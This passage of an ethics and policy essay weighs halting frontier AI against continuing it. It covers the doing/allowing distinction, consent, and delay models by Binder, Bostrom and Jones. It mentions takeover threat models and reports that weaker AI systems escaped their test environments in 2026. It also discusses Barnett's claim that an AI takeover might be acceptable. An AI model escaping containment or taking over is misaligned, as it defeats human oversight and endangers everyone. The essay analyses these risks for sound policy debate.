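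Decision-makers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Vredenburgh thinks short-term thinking will probably lead politicians to judge one model at a time, as it has with climate change.

The problem also arises when no single system could cause a catastrophe. Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as an abrupt takeover, and risks that accumulate as AI spreads through connected institutions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their reserves. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually the system became so fragile that one shock could spread through all of it. AI could weaken armies, markets and public services in a similar way, without any early accident serious enough to warn people.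 Vredenburgh suggests stress-testing whole systems, as central banks now do, instead of examining only the latest addition.

She also considers the hope that an accident will lead governments to ban powerful AI if precaution does not. The accident would have to be bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to end civilisation. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

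A halt has the same problem of scope. Suppose it adds 0.01% a year to the chance of extinction, compared with the present course. A one-day halt then adds about one in 3.7 million, a year one in 10,000 and fifty years about one in 200. A government that tolerates an added risk of at most one in a million per decision would have to reject a year-long halt, but it could extend a halt forever by approving three days at a time.

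Some dangers of a halt are even easier to miss day by day because they do not grow at a steady rate. The Institute for Progress's figures suggest that an American halt of much more than a year could give China the lead. A long enough series of extensions might also cause permanent stagnation. No single week or extension would cause either outcome.

Both sides can make their own option look safer by describing it narrowly. A critic of a halt might compare building one more model with a permanent ban, while a supporter might compare a six-month pause with the creation of superintelligence. It would be fairer to compare both options over the same period, whether six months or fifty years, and to include what each makes more likely later. If a six-month pause has a 20% chance of lasting for decades, that chance is part of its risk. If companies will use the next model to build a more dangerous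 one, the risk of that later model counts too.

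## Imposing risk versus withholding benefits

Suppose both sides agree on a baseline and a comparison period, and agree that developing frontier AI and halting it are equally likely to end in catastrophe. A supporter of a halt can still argue that the two are not morally equal. A company whose AI system kills people has harmed them, whereas a company that declines to build a system that would have saved people has only let them die. Most people think killing needs a stronger justification than letting die. If they are right, supporters of the unquantifiability rule have a reason to restrict it to dangers that people impose.

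### Killing and letting die

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared a judge with the driver of a runaway trolley. The judge can frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people. The driver can turn from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Foot thought the driver may turn but the judge must not execute the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, her explanation is that the driver will kill someone whatever he does, while the judge can let people die instead of killing anyone.

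Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or remove a barrier that would have stopped it. Doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing harm violates at most a right to be helped, which is usually weaker.

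Warren Quinn argued that people's bodies belong to them only if they have strong rights against harm. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his own wishes would not matter. Quinn also thought that failing to act can count as killing. Suppose a train passenger could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the passenger kills the person, because the train's motion serves the passenger's purpose. An AI company that left a dangerous system running because it was profitable would be in much the same position.

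Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument doesn't show what is special about rights against harm. She argued that people could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap. On her account, a person does harm if an unbroken chain of events leads from her behaviour to the victim. If her behaviour matters only because something was missing, such as a rock she didn't put in front of a runaway car, she normally allows the harm. But she does harm if the missing barrier belonged to the victim. Doing harm intrudes on what belongs to someone else. A duty to prevent every harm would also do this, because it would put each person's body and belongings at everyone else's service. Woollard concludes that people need both protection from harm and some freedom not to help.

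James Rachels doubted that the distinction matters in itself. In his two stories, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn answers that one act can be harder to justify than another even though both are equally bad when unjustified. The police need less reason to enter a house than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. On this view, a government that blocked a vaccine for no good reason could be as blameworthy as one that released a virus.

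The wording of a choice may also distort people's intuitions about it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the plans were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble, though the outcomes were the same. People might likewise judge a halt differently if they thought of "cures forgone" instead of "patients killed". Frances Kamm replies that the distinction between harming people and failing to help them matters even if everyone involved faces a loss. For example, a driver taking five healthy people to get snake antivenom before a plague of snakes arrives still must not run over a sixth person who is in the way.

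### From certain harm to risk

Foot's judge knows that he would be killing someone, whereas AI developers only risk doing so. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) extend the distinction to uncertain outcomes with a pair of magic dice. You get a dollar for rolling them. If the total is below average, you also save a life, but otherwise you kill someone. MacAskill and Mogensen think that anyone who gives extra weight to doing harm should refuse to roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing someone.

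In one approach, a person ranks outcomes by the strength of her moral reasons to favour them, taking into account whether she caused the harm herself, and then weights each outcome by its probability. In a simple version, a death she causes counts *w* times as much as one she allows. Suppose a new AI system would cause a catastrophe with probability *p* but would prevent an equally bad one that otherwise has probability *q*. On this view, a company should decline to build the system if *w* × *p* is greater than *q*. If *p* and *q* are equal, it should decline whenever *w* is above 1.

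Developers might say that nobody knows how their systems could cause a catastrophe, so it is unclear whether they would be doing harm or allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer a similar point with the example of a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press a button on top, and the machinery runs and a person in the front row dies, you have killed her even though you don't know how the box works.

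They also describe an arms trader who knows that if he refuses to supply a brutal dictator, a less scrupulous competitor will. He should still refuse, so knowing that others would do the harm does not excuse him. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that knows its rivals will train a similar model. The example also suggests that people can do harm through someone else's choices, as a company might if its model helped a terrorist make a virus. But the trader foresees what his customer will do. A company that sells a model to millions of people and tries to stop misuse is less closely involved in what one of them does.

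### Consent and who gains

People may impose some risks on others who agree to them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström points out that OpenAI's chief executive had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

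It isn't obvious how he could have asked them. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large project, but if a majority decides, the minority can't opt out. Hansson thinks majority decisions of this kind should no longer be called informed consent. Häggström settles for collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the risks of AI and the campaigns focus on them. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticises Bostrom for leaving consent out of his argument for building superintelligence soon.

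The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest extinction risk from AI they would accept, which he calls their Faust parameter. His own is 2%. If people voted according to their Faust parameters, a majority could approve a risk that nearly half of voters found intolerable. This is a serious limitation, but voting would still be much better than letting a few executives apply their own numbers to everyone.

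The gains from AI are also less evenly spread than the danger. Extinction would kill everybody, but investors and paying customers would probably receive most of the early benefits. A farmer who never uses a chatbot faces the same risk as its developer. Companies could weaken this complaint by sharing the profits widely, but they couldn't compensate people who had died.

A developer might reply that consent is unnecessary if everyone's prospects improve. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss an example of Kamm's in which a town considers buying a self-driving ambulance. Its software would keep it from braking for a pedestrian if more than one patient on board would die as a result. Every resident might be safer overall, since anyone could be a patient or a pedestrian. They think it would still be wrong for the town to run the service. Many people will find that hard to accept, especially if every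 resident has voted for the ambulance, but it is a reason not to treat a benefit to everyone as a substitute for asking them.

A halt also burdens people without their consent, including patients who would die waiting for a cure. Supporters of a halt can say that a person has a right to refuse danger to her own body but no comparable right to make a company invent a drug for her. This works as a reply to patients who complain about the company, but it is much less convincing as a reply to patients whose government has forbidden the company to try.

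### Stopping a rescue

A company that decides not to build a more capable model withholds its own work, so it clearly allows, rather than causes, any harm the model would have prevented. A state that bans others from building one interferes with people who might have prevented that harm. Philosophers disagree about whether such interference causes harm or only allows it, and they often discuss these cases as the removal of a safety net.

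Jeff McMahan argues that whether withdrawing protection does harm or merely allows it depends partly on who provided the protection. Suppose a firefighter puts a net under a burning building, and an enemy of the man who has jumped pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill him. Now suppose that, because of a misunderstanding, your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop him. You seem only to let the villagers die. On McMahan's account, people who withdraw protection allow harm rather than do it only if they provided the protection themselves and it either needs more from them or isn't yet working. A government that bans a company's model did not provide the model, so by this test the ban looks like doing harm.

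Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing harm or allowing it. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett would count every such removal as doing, while Foot counted it as allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between the two. Matthew Hanser puts preventing a rescue in a category of its own. He thinks it is morally like allowing harm, except that it is worse if the resources the victim needed do not belong to the person who interferes. All these accounts fit a ban on AI development imperfectly, because the protective AI does not exist yet. The state would be preventing people from building a protection rather than removing one.

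The ban may also stop a company from doing harm, which is much easier to defend. The table compares five choices as if everyone knew what the model would do.

| Choice | Similar everyday case | Doing or allowing? |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a model that kills people | Running someone over | Doing |
| A company declines to build a model that would have saved people | Not throwing a life preserver | Allowing |
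| A state bans a safe model that would have saved people | Keeping a firefighter from using a net | Disputed |
| A state bans a model that would have killed people | Stopping a driver before he hits someone | Neither, because it prevents harm |
| A state permits a model that kills people | Letting that driver pass | Usually allowing |

In practice a legislature does not know which kind of model it is banning, and one model could both save people and kill them. In another of Foot's examples, a driver is hurrying to rescue five people from the tide, and the only road that gets him there in time is blocked by someone he would have to run over. A police officer who stops him prevents the rescue, but the driver had no right to carry it out that way. If training a model imposes an unacceptable danger on everyone, the state can defend a ban on the same grounds. If the danger is more like that of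 an ordinary ambulance driving fast, stopping the training would be wrong. How to classify the ban therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, which the two sides dispute.

The distinction also applies to some alleged dangers of a halt more than others. A government does harm by any account if it starts a nuclear war by bombing foreign data centres to enforce a halt, or if it uses its inspection powers to set up a tyranny. If a rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, the rival does most of the harm. Supporters of a halt can use the moral reply for lost medical defences, but not for the dangers of enforcement.

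### Can a government merely allow harm?

Some legal scholars think that governments cannot use the distinction at all. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, assume for the sake of argument that each execution deters about eighteen murders. They imagine a government choosing between two sets of criminal laws, identical except that one includes the death penalty. Under that assumption, more people die if the government chooses the set without it. They argue that this choice is as much an action as the other, because some set of laws will be in force either way.

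They compare a government that claims merely to omit something with an absolute monarch who writes the law on homicide and sets the punishments, then says that as a private person she is free not to intervene when her subjects kill each other. They also argue that the best reasons for the distinction apply only to individuals. For instance, a duty to help strangers would restrict a private person's liberty, but officials can't complain that protecting citizens restricts theirs.

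By this argument, a legislature chooses between allowing companies to train frontier models and forbidding it. It would have to compare the dangers of each choice directly, because it could not excuse deaths from a halt by saying that it had only allowed them, or deaths from AI by saying that companies had caused them.

The philosopher Adam Hosein replies in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* that Sunstein and Vermeule confuse allowing harm with doing nothing. A driver whose car has mounted the pavement has to steer away to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and a driver who does nothing still kills the pedestrian. Similarly, both packages of laws involve a lot of government action, but only one involves the government killing people. Hosein accepts that more people would have lived if the government had chosen differently. The five people in the tide would also have lived if the driver had chosen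 differently, but nobody says the driver killed them by refusing to run someone over.

Sunstein and Vermeule also point out that governments have a special duty to protect their citizens. Hosein answers that this duty strengthens the reasons not to harm citizens as well as the reasons to help them. A bodyguard fails in her duty if she lets someone punch her employer, but also if she punches him herself. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, likewise denies that special duties make failing to deter a murder equivalent to carrying out an execution. Part of her case is that executions kill on purpose, which helps explain why they are wrong but doesn't help much with AI, since neither a legislature that permits training nor one that bans it is trying to kill anyone.

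Hosein's most relevant example for a halt is about self-defence. An attacker breaks your legs with a baseball bat, and you could have blocked the blows if someone hadn't tied your hands. The person who tied them shares responsibility for your injuries. Governments tie people's hands whenever they restrict the use of force in self-defence. Hosein thinks they may do so because everyone is safer when the state enforces rights, and this shared benefit makes the restrictions fair. A government could defend a halt in the same way, but only if the halt made people safer. If it left them more exposed to pandemics than they had been to AI, they could complain that the state had tied their hands without giving them the benefit that would justify it.

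Hosein also denies that a government authorises whatever it fails to prohibit. This makes it easier to say that a government merely allows a catastrophe caused by an unregulated company. A government is more closely involved if it reviews a model and approves its release, as the White House may be now that it checks frontier models in advance. So even if Hosein is right, the distinction gives much clearer guidance to a company deciding whether to build AI than to a legislature deciding whether to ban it.

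### The paralysis argument

Supporters of a halt who rely on the distinction face another difficulty. Almost any action changes who is born, as in the example of delaying drivers by helping someone across a road. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that some of the people who exist because you drove to the supermarket will cause fatal accidents, and so will some of their descendants. Your trip will also prevent other accidents. Greaves would let you ignore both effects because they cancel out, but they do not cancel if doing harm counts for more than doing good. Every trip is then like a roll of the magic dice, and you should do as little as possible, ideally by sitting still.

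MacAskill and Mogensen use this absurd conclusion, which they don't endorse, to question whether doing harm is so much harder to justify than withholding benefits. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, which would give people a strong enough reason to act.

As in the paralysis argument, a critic who raises the symmetry objection applies a reasonable-sounding rule to effects that its supporters had overlooked and finds that it forbids far too much. In the paralysis argument, the rule still permits a person to sit still, because someone who sits still mostly allows things to happen. In the symmetry objection, the rule permits no option, because every catastrophe that a halt might lead to also counts. Supporters of a halt can escape the symmetry objection by restricting their rule to harm that people do, but a strict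 version of that rule is the target of the paralysis argument. It would forbid a company to train a frontier model, but also forbid a government to pass and enforce a ban, because the ban would affect the lives of billions of people for centuries.

They could answer that remote effects matter only if there is a specific reason to expect them. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers a reply based on whether an action raises anyone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. Driving to the supermarket does not noticeably raise any particular person's risk through its effects on future generations. Training a frontier model plausibly does raise people's risk, so a constraint limited to such actions would still apply to developers. But there are also specific reasons to think that a ban could raise some risks, including war over its enforcement, so the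 reply can justify everyday actions like driving but does not settle the dispute about AI.

### Billions of lives on both sides

Most philosophers who accept a constraint against killing think it gives way when enough lives are at stake. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that eighteen lives saved for each execution would plausibly be enough. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an easier case, in which someone may kill one person to save billions because the benefit is so much larger than the harm.

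High stakes do not override the distinction between imposing risk and withholding benefits when they are equal on both sides. Kamm imagines a trolley heading for five people, with five others on a side track. A bystander must not turn it, because she would kill five people to save only five. The answer would presumably be the same with four billion people on each track. So if development and a halt were equally dangerous, the distinction could favour a company that declined to build, however many lives were involved.

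It is far less plausible that the distinction outweighs a large difference in risk. In Foot's example, the driver may not kill one person even to save five. Suppose a company therefore counts the deaths it causes five times as heavily as those it allows. It would refuse to build a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, even if the system would remove a 4% chance of extinction from other causes. With eight billion people alive, refusing would raise expected deaths by 240 million. That would be hard to defend for anyone who thinks the constraint may be broken to save eighteen lives.

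The victims are also the same people in either case. Foot's driver would sacrifice one person to save five others, which Quinn's argument that a person's body belongs to her was meant to rule out. Extinction kills everyone, whether AI or a virus causes it, so a company that accepted the smaller danger would not be sacrificing one group for another. Each person would have her own reason to prefer the smaller danger. She might still object that nobody asked her, just as a patient can refuse an operation that would improve her chances. The need for consent is therefore harder to set aside than the extra weight given to doing harm.

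The distinction can reasonably break a tie, and perhaps outweigh a small difference in risk. Supporters of the unquantifiability rule have trouble using the distinction even in these cases, because they say nobody can put a limit on either danger, so they cannot tell whether the two are close.

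## Weighing the two sets of risks with numbers

People have to compare the risks of halting AI development with those of continuing it to tell whether they are similar in size. They can do part of this comparison without precise estimates, by working out which estimates would change the decision. Regulators face the same problem whenever a safety measure creates dangers of its own.

### Risks on both sides of a measure

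*Risk versus Risk*, by Graham and Wiener, collects cases in which a measure against one danger increased another. For example, equipment that cleans the air can produce hazardous solid waste. The danger officials set out to reduce is the target risk, and any danger their measure creates or increases is a countervailing risk. Risk-risk analysis compares the two. It should also cover side benefits, which are incidental reductions in other dangers, and options that lower both sets of risks.

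| Part of the analysis | For a halt to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Target risks | Developers lose control of a superintelligence, or attackers use more capable AI to engineer a pandemic |
| Countervailing risks | People lack defences that AI would have supplied, a less careful state takes the lead, governments abuse their powers of inspection, or technology stagnates |
| Side benefits | Workers have longer to adapt, and new AI agents do not break into companies' computers |
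| Options that lower both | Exempting defensive tools, building vaccine factories, and agreeing on inspections with rival states before halting |

Pandemics are both a target risk and a countervailing risk, so an analyst should count only AI's net effect on them. The two sets of risks may also fall on different people. A halt that delayed a cancer treatment would harm today's patients, while many of the people it protected from AI would be young or not yet born.

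In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel calls this method "clearly biased against environmental regulation", because the people who use it look for a rule's unintended harms and ignore its unintended benefits. The reviewer, the philosopher Neil Manson, replies that this is a criticism of those people, not of the method. He points out that Steel makes this distinction elsewhere, when he defends risk analysis against the charge that its practitioners serve industry. Manson is right, but his reply helps only if analysts do look for the unintended benefits.

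Manson also worries that Steel's principle counts the same harm two or three times. It favours caution when scientists assess the evidence, when governments choose a decision rule and when regulators apply it. Someone considering a halt could make this mistake by starting with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of AI risk and then giving catastrophes extra weight.

Analysts can also compare too few options. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* argues that the leading method in research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight neglects other exceptional responses to climate change, and is therefore likely to encourage too much reliance on reflecting sunlight. An analyst who compared only unrestricted AI development with a permanent worldwide ban would likewise miss most of the options in the last row of the table.

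### How long to wait

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a simple model for deciding how long to delay superintelligence. In it, *p* is the chance that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if launched now, and safety research reduces *p* by a fraction *s* each year. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk of *b* a year, which a successful superintelligence would remove.

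Waiting another year lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by about *s* × *p*. It also adds a chance *b* of some other catastrophe. That matters only in the cases where AI would have gone well, so the loss from waiting is *b* × (1 − *p*). People should wait as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

*p* = *b*/(*s* + *b*),

and that is the best time to launch. Calculus gives the same answer. If *p* starts at *p*₀, the chance of surviving both dangers with a launch after *t* years is e⁻ᵇᵗ × (1 − *p*₀e⁻ˢᵗ), which is highest when *p* has fallen to *b*/(*s* + *b*).

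If *p* starts at 10%, *s* is 5% and *b* is 0.1%, people should launch when *p* reaches about 2%, which takes about 33 years. Waiting raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 95%. If *b* is 1% instead, people should launch at once, because *p* is already below the threshold of about 17%.

The table gives the best wait for other values, with *p* starting at 10%.

| Background hazard (*b*) | *s* = 1% | *s* = 5% | *s* = 20% |
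|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 231 years | 78 years | 26 years |
| 0.1% a year | 10 years | 33 years | 15 years |
| 1% a year | None | None | 4 years |

In the middle row, the wait is longest for the middle value of *s*. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait reduces the danger enough if research is very fast.

Reasonable people could disagree by this much. The estimates cited earlier of the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics differ more than 200-fold, and nobody has measured *s*. A hazard of 1% a year is ten times the figure Stern used, but *b* should also include any danger that the halt itself creates each year, such as the chance that a secret project recklessly builds a superintelligence. If that chance is 0.9% a year and the ordinary background hazard is 0.1%, *b* is 1%, and with *s* at 5% the halt is a mistake.

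Binder also points out that a government may face a higher hazard than humanity. A state that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%. With *s* at 5%, it would have reason to launch a superintelligence with a 17% chance of killing everyone, although humanity as a whole should wait until that chance had fallen to about 2%.

### Break-even analysis

When American agencies cannot estimate a rule's benefit, they sometimes ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule. This method, called break-even analysis, is useful here because people may be able to compare two quantities they cannot measure.

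In Binder's model, waiting is worthwhile if *s* is greater than *b* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. When *p* is 10%, *s* has to be more than nine times *b*, so with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, safety research would have to cut the danger from AI by just over 0.9% a year, which seems easy. With a hazard of 1%, it would have to cut the danger by more than 9%. When *p* is 50%, *s* only has to exceed *b*.

People can also calculate how much danger a halt could add before it stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a ten-year halt reduces the risk from AI from 10% to about 6%, while the background hazard adds about 1%. The chance of survival is then 93%, compared with 90% without the halt. If the halt also creates a further danger, such as a war over enforcement, it is still worthwhile as long as the chance of that catastrophe is below about 3.2%. A critic who relies on these figures has to describe dangers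 that add up to more than 3.2%, and supporters have to explain why the total is lower.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, recommends that agencies start by estimating benefits and costs even when the risk is catastrophic, because doing nothing is also a bet. But he warns against taking the results too literally, since a tiny and uncertain probability of an enormous harm can dominate the calculation, and he asks for a convincing argument in words as well.

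A defender of the unquantifiability rule can accept that every choice implies a bet and still deny that anyone knows whether the bet is good. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 50% and *b* anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the *s* needed to justify waiting runs from 0.01% to 99% a year. Break-even analysis reduces the disagreement only for people who can narrow at least some of these ranges.

### Superintelligence as surgery

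Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares developing it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without a bypass operation, her chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. He argues that everyone is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

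His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If they survive the launch, they have an average of 1,400 years left, because he assumes superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

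The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom's model of waiting for safety research works like Binder's, except that it replaces the background hazard with ordinary deaths. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 years left. This death rate is 25 times a background hazard of 0.1%, so it makes waiting much less attractive. With *s* at 5%, people should launch once the risk falls to 32%, instead of waiting for 2%. So if the risk starts at 10%, waiting 33 years maximises humanity's chance of survival, while launching at once maximises the life expectancy of existing people.

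A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. If the risk starts at 80%, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about 14 years if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, 18 years if it cuts it by 5% a year, and five years if it cuts it by 50% a year.

However, a constant death rate exaggerates the number of people who would die during a short delay, because most people alive now will die later, when they are old. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population rather than 2.5%. At a death rate of 0.8%, people should launch when the risk is about 12%, if *s* is still 5%. With a starting risk of 20%, existing people would benefit from waiting several years, whereas in Bostrom's model they should not wait at all.

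The best time also depends on a person's age and health. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of 66%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 23%. Old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents', but Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He adds that poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that prioritizes the worst off has a reason to hurry.

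He also considers people who care less about benefits the further away they are. A discount rate of 3% a year reduces the value of living for centuries, so it usually justifies a longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and *s* is 5%, the best delay rises from about nine years to 15. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the best delay falls to about six years. Aversion to risk lengthens the delay again. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

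### A short pause at the end

These calculations assume that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects most of the progress to come after developers have built an AGI and before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the system itself, rather than only its predecessors, and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

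In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to pause for a few months or years at that stage. It can even be worth speeding up earlier development to get there sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In this model, the best plan is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. But his tests can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

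This plan relies on developers containing an AGI while they study it, but weaker systems escaped from OpenAI's test environments in 2026. A company would also have to be far enough ahead to pause without losing its lead, and Bostrom himself says any lead is currently a few months.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that his models assume somebody can choose the timing, when nobody fully controls it. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are familiar, such as a rush of progress after the pause ends and a police state to enforce the pause, but others are less so. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If governments exempt national security, AI development may move into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A recession caused by the pause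 could make people more hostile to each other.

A pause might also last too long because the people in charge never feel ready to launch. Even if they are rational, whoever is in charge at any given time may be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time they are old, others will have replaced them.

He most favours a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to lead to bureaucracy and military control. A worldwide ban without military exemptions could avoid some of those problems but would be the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

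After listing the 14 dangers, Bostrom gives one short paragraph to possible side benefits, such as more money for safety research. Steel's complaint about one-sided analysis is partly justified here. A pause could also go better than planned, for instance if inspections built trust between the United States and China.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry to build superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only the welfare of existing people mattered. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and leaving the welfare of future generations for another time.

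He also doubts that existing people want what the model assumes they want. Suppose someone asked them what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective as a complete view of ethics, but thinks it may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence over a decision. He added that governments already do much more for living citizens than for all the people who might exist in the distant future. That is a good defence of studying the perspective, but it doesn't answer the point about preferences. People alive now can care about what happens after they die, and the model leaves this out.

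Even a modest concern for the future can change the result. One critic in that discussion supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. By Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 10% and *s* at 5%, they would wait about five and a half years instead of launching at once, and the risk would fall to about 7.6%.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the share of the population that dies. Under the model, killing 97% of people for certain is then acceptable if the other 3% get 1,400 years each, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. A 97% chance of extinction has the same effect on average life expectancy, and it would probably leave nobody alive. This suggests that most people do not judge such choices by average life expectancy alone.

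Critics also complain that Bostrom neglects other ways to extend life. He does consider one case in which medicine reduces age-related decline by 90% within five years. Existing people could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with no greater risk of dying than they now face over ten years. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and even a modest probability would matter. If people had a 20% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, their average remaining life would be 312 years instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 78%.

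Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later) would be a reason to wait longer. But he said that longevity research has been slow so far and that very few people choose cryonics.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom himself made one of the best-known arguments for putting safety before speed in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He argued that a civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of people for billions of years. An existential catastrophe would destroy all of this potential, whereas delay wastes only a little of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, if the usable future lasts a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses 1% of it, which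 equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything.

On this impersonal view, the deaths during a delay count for very little compared with the risk of extinction. Up to 62 million people might die because of each year of waiting. But if ten quadrillion people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would save 100 million lives in expectation. The main reason to hurry is the background hazard, so Binder's model applies with little change.

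In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this kind of argument implies people should reduce existential risk even if it demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation, a principle that a democratic government cannot adopt as policy. They still think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it.

Matthew Barnett objects that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build a future civilisation, but an AI that took over could build one itself. If AIs can have good lives, an impersonal view should count them. Barnett accepts that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but argues that if their interests are the reason to delay, their interest in new medicines matters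 too.

Barnett allows that a utilitarian could argue for delay by claiming that AIs would lack consciousness or have worse values, but he says people who favour delay rarely make that case. A critic replied that nobody has shown an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that there is equally little evidence that it would be less valuable.

If an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction *v* of a human one, a takeover loses only 1 − *v* of the future's value, so people should launch when *p* falls to *b*/[(*s* + *b*)(1 − *v*)]. With the earlier figures of 10%, 5% and 0.1%, a *v* of one half cuts the best wait from 33 years to 19. Barnett's argument removes the case for waiting only if *v* is above about 0.8, and total ignorance about *v* doesn't support a figure that high. *v* could even be negative, if the AIs suffered or caused suffering.

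### Growth, lives and money

Charles Jones compares the danger from AI with its effect on economic growth. In his 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. The planner should stop once people value a year of life at more than ten times their yearly consumption, because a 1% chance of losing their lives then outweighs 10% more consumption.

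In Jones's example, people initially value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. This value rises faster when γ, the parameter from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, is higher. If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer but has a 33% chance of killing them all. If γ is 2, she stops after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%.

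She should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because longer lives do not lose value the way extra consumption does. This brings Jones's model closer to Bostrom's. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses for safety work and growth from sources other than AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for taking large risks, because people who stop using the AI can still get richer.

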